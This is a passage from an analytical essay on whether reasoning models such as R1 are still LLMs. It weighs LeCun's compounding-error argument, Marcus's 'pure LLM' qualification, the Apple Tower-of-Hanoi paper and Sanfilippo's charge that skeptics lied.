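The word "activates" also understates the value of reliability, since Sanfilippo was defending *useful* reasoning. Li and colleagues gave Meta's Llama-3.1-8B a sample of GSM8K problems, and it answered 13.3% correctly in normal use. When they sampled eight answers per problem, at least one was right for 44.7% of the problems, but the most common answer was right for only 18.7%. Someone who doesn't already know the solution has no easy way to pick out the correct answers. So even if V3-Base could already produce every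 solution R1-Zero found, RL raised the share of AIME problems the model solved from about one in six to more than three in four.

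## Whether the skeptics were wrong and changed their account

People who called LLMs a dead end were making at least three different claims:

- LLMs cannot do useful reasoning.
- LLMs cannot solve problems unlike those in their training data.
- LLMs alone will not lead to general intelligence.

R1's results contradicted the claim about useful reasoning but were hardly evidence against the one about general intelligence. They were weaker evidence against the claim about new problems, because a competition problem can be new in its details and still resemble hundreds of older ones. Whether a skeptic was wrong therefore depends on what he had said, and the two best-known skeptics, Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus, had said different things.

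### LeCun's argument from compounding errors

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the leading prize in computer science, and was Meta's chief AI scientist when Sanfilippo wrote his essay. He set out his best-known technical objection to LLMs in a post that a Japanese web page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, reproduces. Suppose that each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then:

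P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If the error rate per token, e, is 1%, a 500-token answer is entirely correct about 0.7% of the time, and a 10,000-token chain of thought practically never is. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that the probability of an entirely correct answer halves about every 70 tokens at that rate, or every 700 if e is 0.1%. LeCun accepted that training could reduce e, but he thought the problem would remain as long as LLMs were autoregressive.

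The algebra is correct, but it assumes that errors are independent, meaning a mistake at one token does not change the chance of a mistake at the next. LeCun stated this assumption on his slides, which PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes. He called it a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, according to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* Miranda points out that the formula also treats every error as permanent.

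A chain of thought can break both assumptions. Suppose a model working out 17 × 24 writes that 17 × 4 is 58, checks the step and corrects it to 68. Under LeCun's formula, the answer can no longer be correct after "58", yet the model still arrives at 408. The errors are also not independent, because the mistake becomes part of the model's input, and training can make a correction more likely to follow.

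Miranda suggests comparing LeCun's formula with a model that has two states, on track and off track, and some chance of recovery. If r is the probability that an off-track model recovers at a given step, then after n steps:

P(on track) = r/(r + e) + [e/(r + e)] × (1 − e − r)ⁿ

When r is zero, this is LeCun's formula. When e is 1% and r is 5%, the probability levels off at about 83% as the answer gets longer. Miranda does not settle which version fits real systems better.

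The s1 experiment is a small test of LeCun's formula, which predicts a lower score when the chain of thought is longer. The same model scored slightly higher on AIME when "Wait" was used to lengthen its chains of thought. R1-Zero's growing answers are weaker evidence because training was improving the model at the same time. A commenter in the Hacker News discussion of *I think Yann Lecun was right about LLMs* similarly argued that a better model can write more without going off track.

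Errors can also reinforce each other. Another commenter in that discussion asked xAI's model Grok 3 to name a Magic: The Gathering card whose name contains each of the five vowels once, in alphabetical order. Grok spent ten minutes returning to the same wrong card, apparently about 800 times. In a second attempt, it listed some 600 surplus vowels before stopping. This looks a lot like the failure LeCun predicted, although the commenter agreed that later models might not have the problem.

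### LeCun's position since R1

Before o1 existed, LeCun already doubted that LLMs would lead to superhuman intelligence. Fridman put that view to him in their 2024 interview, according to *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*. In another interview, which Hacker News readers discussed in April 2025, LeCun said that an LLM does a fixed amount of computation for each token and concluded: "There's no reasoning." R1's results had already contradicted this, at least if reasoning means working through a hard problem to a correct answer. Although the computation per token is fixed, a model can do more computation on a harder problem by writing more tokens.

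LeCun has since left Meta and founded AMI Labs, which is developing "world models" meant to predict how the physical world will respond to an action. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he considers LLMs useful but does not expect them to reach real intelligence. According to Brown University (2026), he called the industry's bet that LLMs will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS". He has a financial interest in the question, since AMI Labs has raised over $1 billion to pursue world models.

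LeCun repeated the main point in Seoul on 12 October 2026. Jo (2026) reported in *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world* that he said the next breakthrough would not come from ever-larger language models. His reason, according to Nam (2026) in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, is that LLMs do not reliably understand physical laws or predict the consequences of actions.

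But LeCun made an exception for mathematics and software development. In other fields, he said, current AI only replays knowledge that people have already accumulated (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He explained that mathematics and software development involve predictable sequences, unlike most of the real world (凤凰网, 2026, *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*). He noted that a teenager can learn to drive in a few hours, while nobody has yet built a car that can drive itself everywhere.

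LeCun now lists mathematics and programming among LLMs' strengths, which is hard to reconcile with his earlier argument about compounding errors. Proofs and programs are long and exact, and one wrong step can ruin them, so by that argument they should be some of the worst tasks for an LLM. His claim about general intelligence has stayed the same, and success in mathematics and programming does not refute it.

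That claim rests partly on how much a model can learn from text. In spring 2025, vessenes posted *Any insider takes on Yann LeCun's push against current architectures?* on Hacker News, asking readers to explain LeCun's view. One replied that a model would need thousands of sentences to learn how large lions are, but only two or three pictures. Another answered that "LLM is just the name", since the same kind of network can learn from pictures, video and sound. If such a network ever reached general intelligence, people would presumably argue over whether it was an LLM, as they did with o3.

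### Marcus, "pure LLMs" and the Apple paper

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, says he has been warning for almost thirty years that models like these generalize poorly to cases unlike their training examples. He wants a general intelligence that combines the strengths of people and machines, and has no interest in one that can't do arithmetic. In the title of his post *Game over for pure LLMs*, submitted to Hacker News in autumn 2025, he includes his usual qualification, the word "pure".

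A skeptic who predicts that "pure" LLMs will fail can accept that an LLM combined with something else, such as a calculator or a program that checks proofs, might succeed. The prediction still applies to R1, which antirez called a "pure decoder only autoregressive model", but it may not apply to many commercial products that write and run code while answering. The qualification is reasonable, but it can make the prediction very hard to refute if the skeptic credits every success to the tools and blames every failure on the LLM.

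Testing a model without tools avoids this problem. In the October 2025 discussion of *Reasoning is not model improvement*, Simon Willison objected to a claim that o1 could multiply large numbers only by running Python code. He had used OpenAI's programming interface to show a model multiplying such numbers without Python.

*The Illusion of Thinking*, which Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published in June 2025, seemed to support Marcus. The researchers gave reasoning models puzzles that they could make steadily harder, including River Crossing and the Tower of Hanoi. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The main finding, which Willison quotes in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, was a "complete accuracy collapse beyond certain complexities". As the puzzles got harder,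 the models also reasoned at greater length up to a point, then wrote less despite having tokens to spare.

A model's accuracy can collapse on larger puzzles even if it has learned the method. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 127 moves for seven disks, 1,023 for ten and 4,095 for twelve. Suppose a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time and cannot take a move back. By LeCun's formula, it would solve the seven-disk puzzle 88% of the time, the ten-disk puzzle 36% of the time and the twelve-disk puzzle less than 2% of the time. Such errors do not explain why the models wrote less on the hardest puzzles, which looks more like giving up.

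In *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), who work at Pfizer, praised the study's rigor but argued that its test setup had distorted the conclusion. They call the cliff an "agentic gap", a limit on what the model could do in the test rather than on its reasoning. This is a plausible defense of reasoning models as people use them. But if a model needs to run a program to get past the cliff, Marcus can reply that the successful system is no longer a pure LLM.

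Marcus had discussed the Apple paper under a headline about whether it was a knockout blow for LLMs. That question makes sense only if reasoning models are LLMs, so he agreed with Sanfilippo on this point. If they are, both their successes and their failures should count in judging LLMs.

Skeptics can therefore use Sanfilippo's title to argue that reasoning models inherit the limits of LLMs. The argument works for limits that come from the architecture, such as the fixed computation per token, but not for failures that came from how developers trained earlier chatbots.

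Willison thought the paper had received far more attention than it deserved. He cared whether LLMs were useful, not whether they were the road to general intelligence, and reasoning models were already useful to him. Marcus replied that LLMs had some uses, but that this did not stop him from criticizing "rampant but misguided claims of imminent AGI". Both could be right, since LLMs could be useful without leading to general intelligence.

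### The charge of lying

Sanfilippo repeated his accusation twice in 2025, more harshly the second time. In April he named LeCun in a Hacker News comment. According to Sanfilippo, LeCun first described LLMs as little more than word-probability models, then said they could only regurgitate their training data and would never solve novel questions. When reasoning models solved such problems and o3 did well on ARC, Sanfilippo wrote, LeCun "adjusted again: for AGI we will need more". He added that other researchers on LeCun's side "were wrong, too", and had recently switched to saying that chain of thought made the new models different.

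In December he wrote in another blog post that some people who had once called LLMs very limited now claimed that chain of thought had fundamentally changed the models' nature. He wrote, "They are lying," and gave the same technical reason as in February.

LeCun's record supports part of the April comment. He said that LLMs do not reason, and he later made an exception for mathematics and software that his earlier argument gave little reason to expect. But Sanfilippo has the order wrong on general intelligence. LeCun had publicly doubted it in 2024, before o1, so he did not invent those doubts to explain away o3. In April 2025 he was still mistakenly denying that LLMs reason, but he did not defend this view by saying that reasoning models were something other than LLMs, as Sanfilippo claimed.

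The charge does not fit Marcus well either, at least in his response to the Apple paper, where he treated reasoning models as LLMs. François Chollet did change his assessment when o3 appeared, but he had said before o1 that LLMs would need something like search, so he did not invent the distinction afterwards.

To show that someone lied, Sanfilippo would also have to show that the person didn't believe their own claim. Researchers still disagree about how much RL adds to a base model, so a person could honestly think that the change was fundamental. Sanfilippo offers a more innocent explanation in another post, where he writes that deep models are "poorly understood" and that prominent experts have badly misjudged them in both directions. Some people may well have changed their terminology to save face, but he hasn't named anyone whose statements show it.

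Enthusiasts make the same distinction, which also counts against his explanation. In a later Hacker News exchange, a programmer who admired the new models complained that people still talked about LLMs as if it were 2023. He said modern models are trained to solve tasks and not just to guess the next token. A more skeptical reader replied that RL had not changed the fundamental nature of LLMs.

### How Hacker News readers answered

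The replies below are from discussions of Sanfilippo's April comment and December post, so they address his restatements, not the original essay.

In April, one reader asked why changing one's mind in the face of new evidence should damage a scientist's reputation. The reply was that the evidence had existed all along, since earlier models could already summarize text well, and that a good scientist admits having been wrong. Another reader defended LeCun's central belief that LLMs would not lead to general intelligence as an "educated bet", and better LLMs do not refute such a bet.

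An opponent replied that LeCun kept giving examples of things LLMs would never do, and that LLMs kept doing them. After enough failed predictions, people will doubt the belief behind them. The defender appealed to Imre Lakatos, a philosopher who distinguished the core of a scientific theory from its auxiliary assumptions. A failed prediction damages the core only if the prediction followed from it.

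This seems right, but it helps LeCun less than the defender hoped. Compounding errors were one of his main reasons for thinking autoregressive models would fail, so their success in long mathematical arguments weakens his case. It does not weaken his argument about the physical world, which does not depend on compounding errors.

Some readers of the December post objected that Sanfilippo had no qualifications in AI research. One wrote that success in one field does not make a person worth listening to in another, or remove the need for an argument. Others replied that a blog post is a place to say what one thinks. Credentials matter little for his claim about R1's architecture, which anyone can check, but would matter more for his forecast in the same post that it was "not impossible" for LLMs to reach general intelligence without a fundamentally new approach.

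Readers also disagreed about unusual tasks. One said that LLMs still "fall over backwards" when a task is unlikely to appear in the training data. Another said that they wrote good code whenever a solution already existed on a site such as Stack Overflow, but made up functions when it did not. A defender answered that people also struggle without the relevant knowledge. He added that developers train reasoning on fairly narrow sets of mathematics, programming and science problems, yet this training helps with many other kinds of questions. Both sides were mostly describing their own experience, which varies a lot with the model and the task.

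### Unfamiliar problems since R1

In April 2025, a skeptical Hacker News reader asked for proof that LLMs could create something coherent and algorithmically novel that coverage in the training data could not explain. Another reader objected that a child who uses Lego to build something nobody has imagined has made something new, even though the bricks already existed. Outsiders would also find the training-data condition very hard to check, since developers rarely publish their data.

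The ARC tests set a more practical standard because their tasks are deliberately unfamiliar. According to ARC Prize, GPT-6.2 had scored above 95% on all three versions by November 2026. Even if practice with the format helped, these scores largely refute the claim that AI systems built around language models cannot solve new problems. LeCun concedes part of this point by making an exception for mathematics and software.

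It is less clear whether the systems behind such scores are LLMs in Sanfilippo's sense, because OpenAI and Anthropic keep their designs private. If GPT-6 Astra passes data through the same layers repeatedly, as reported in the press, it differs from R1, but a network of that kind can still generate one token at a time.
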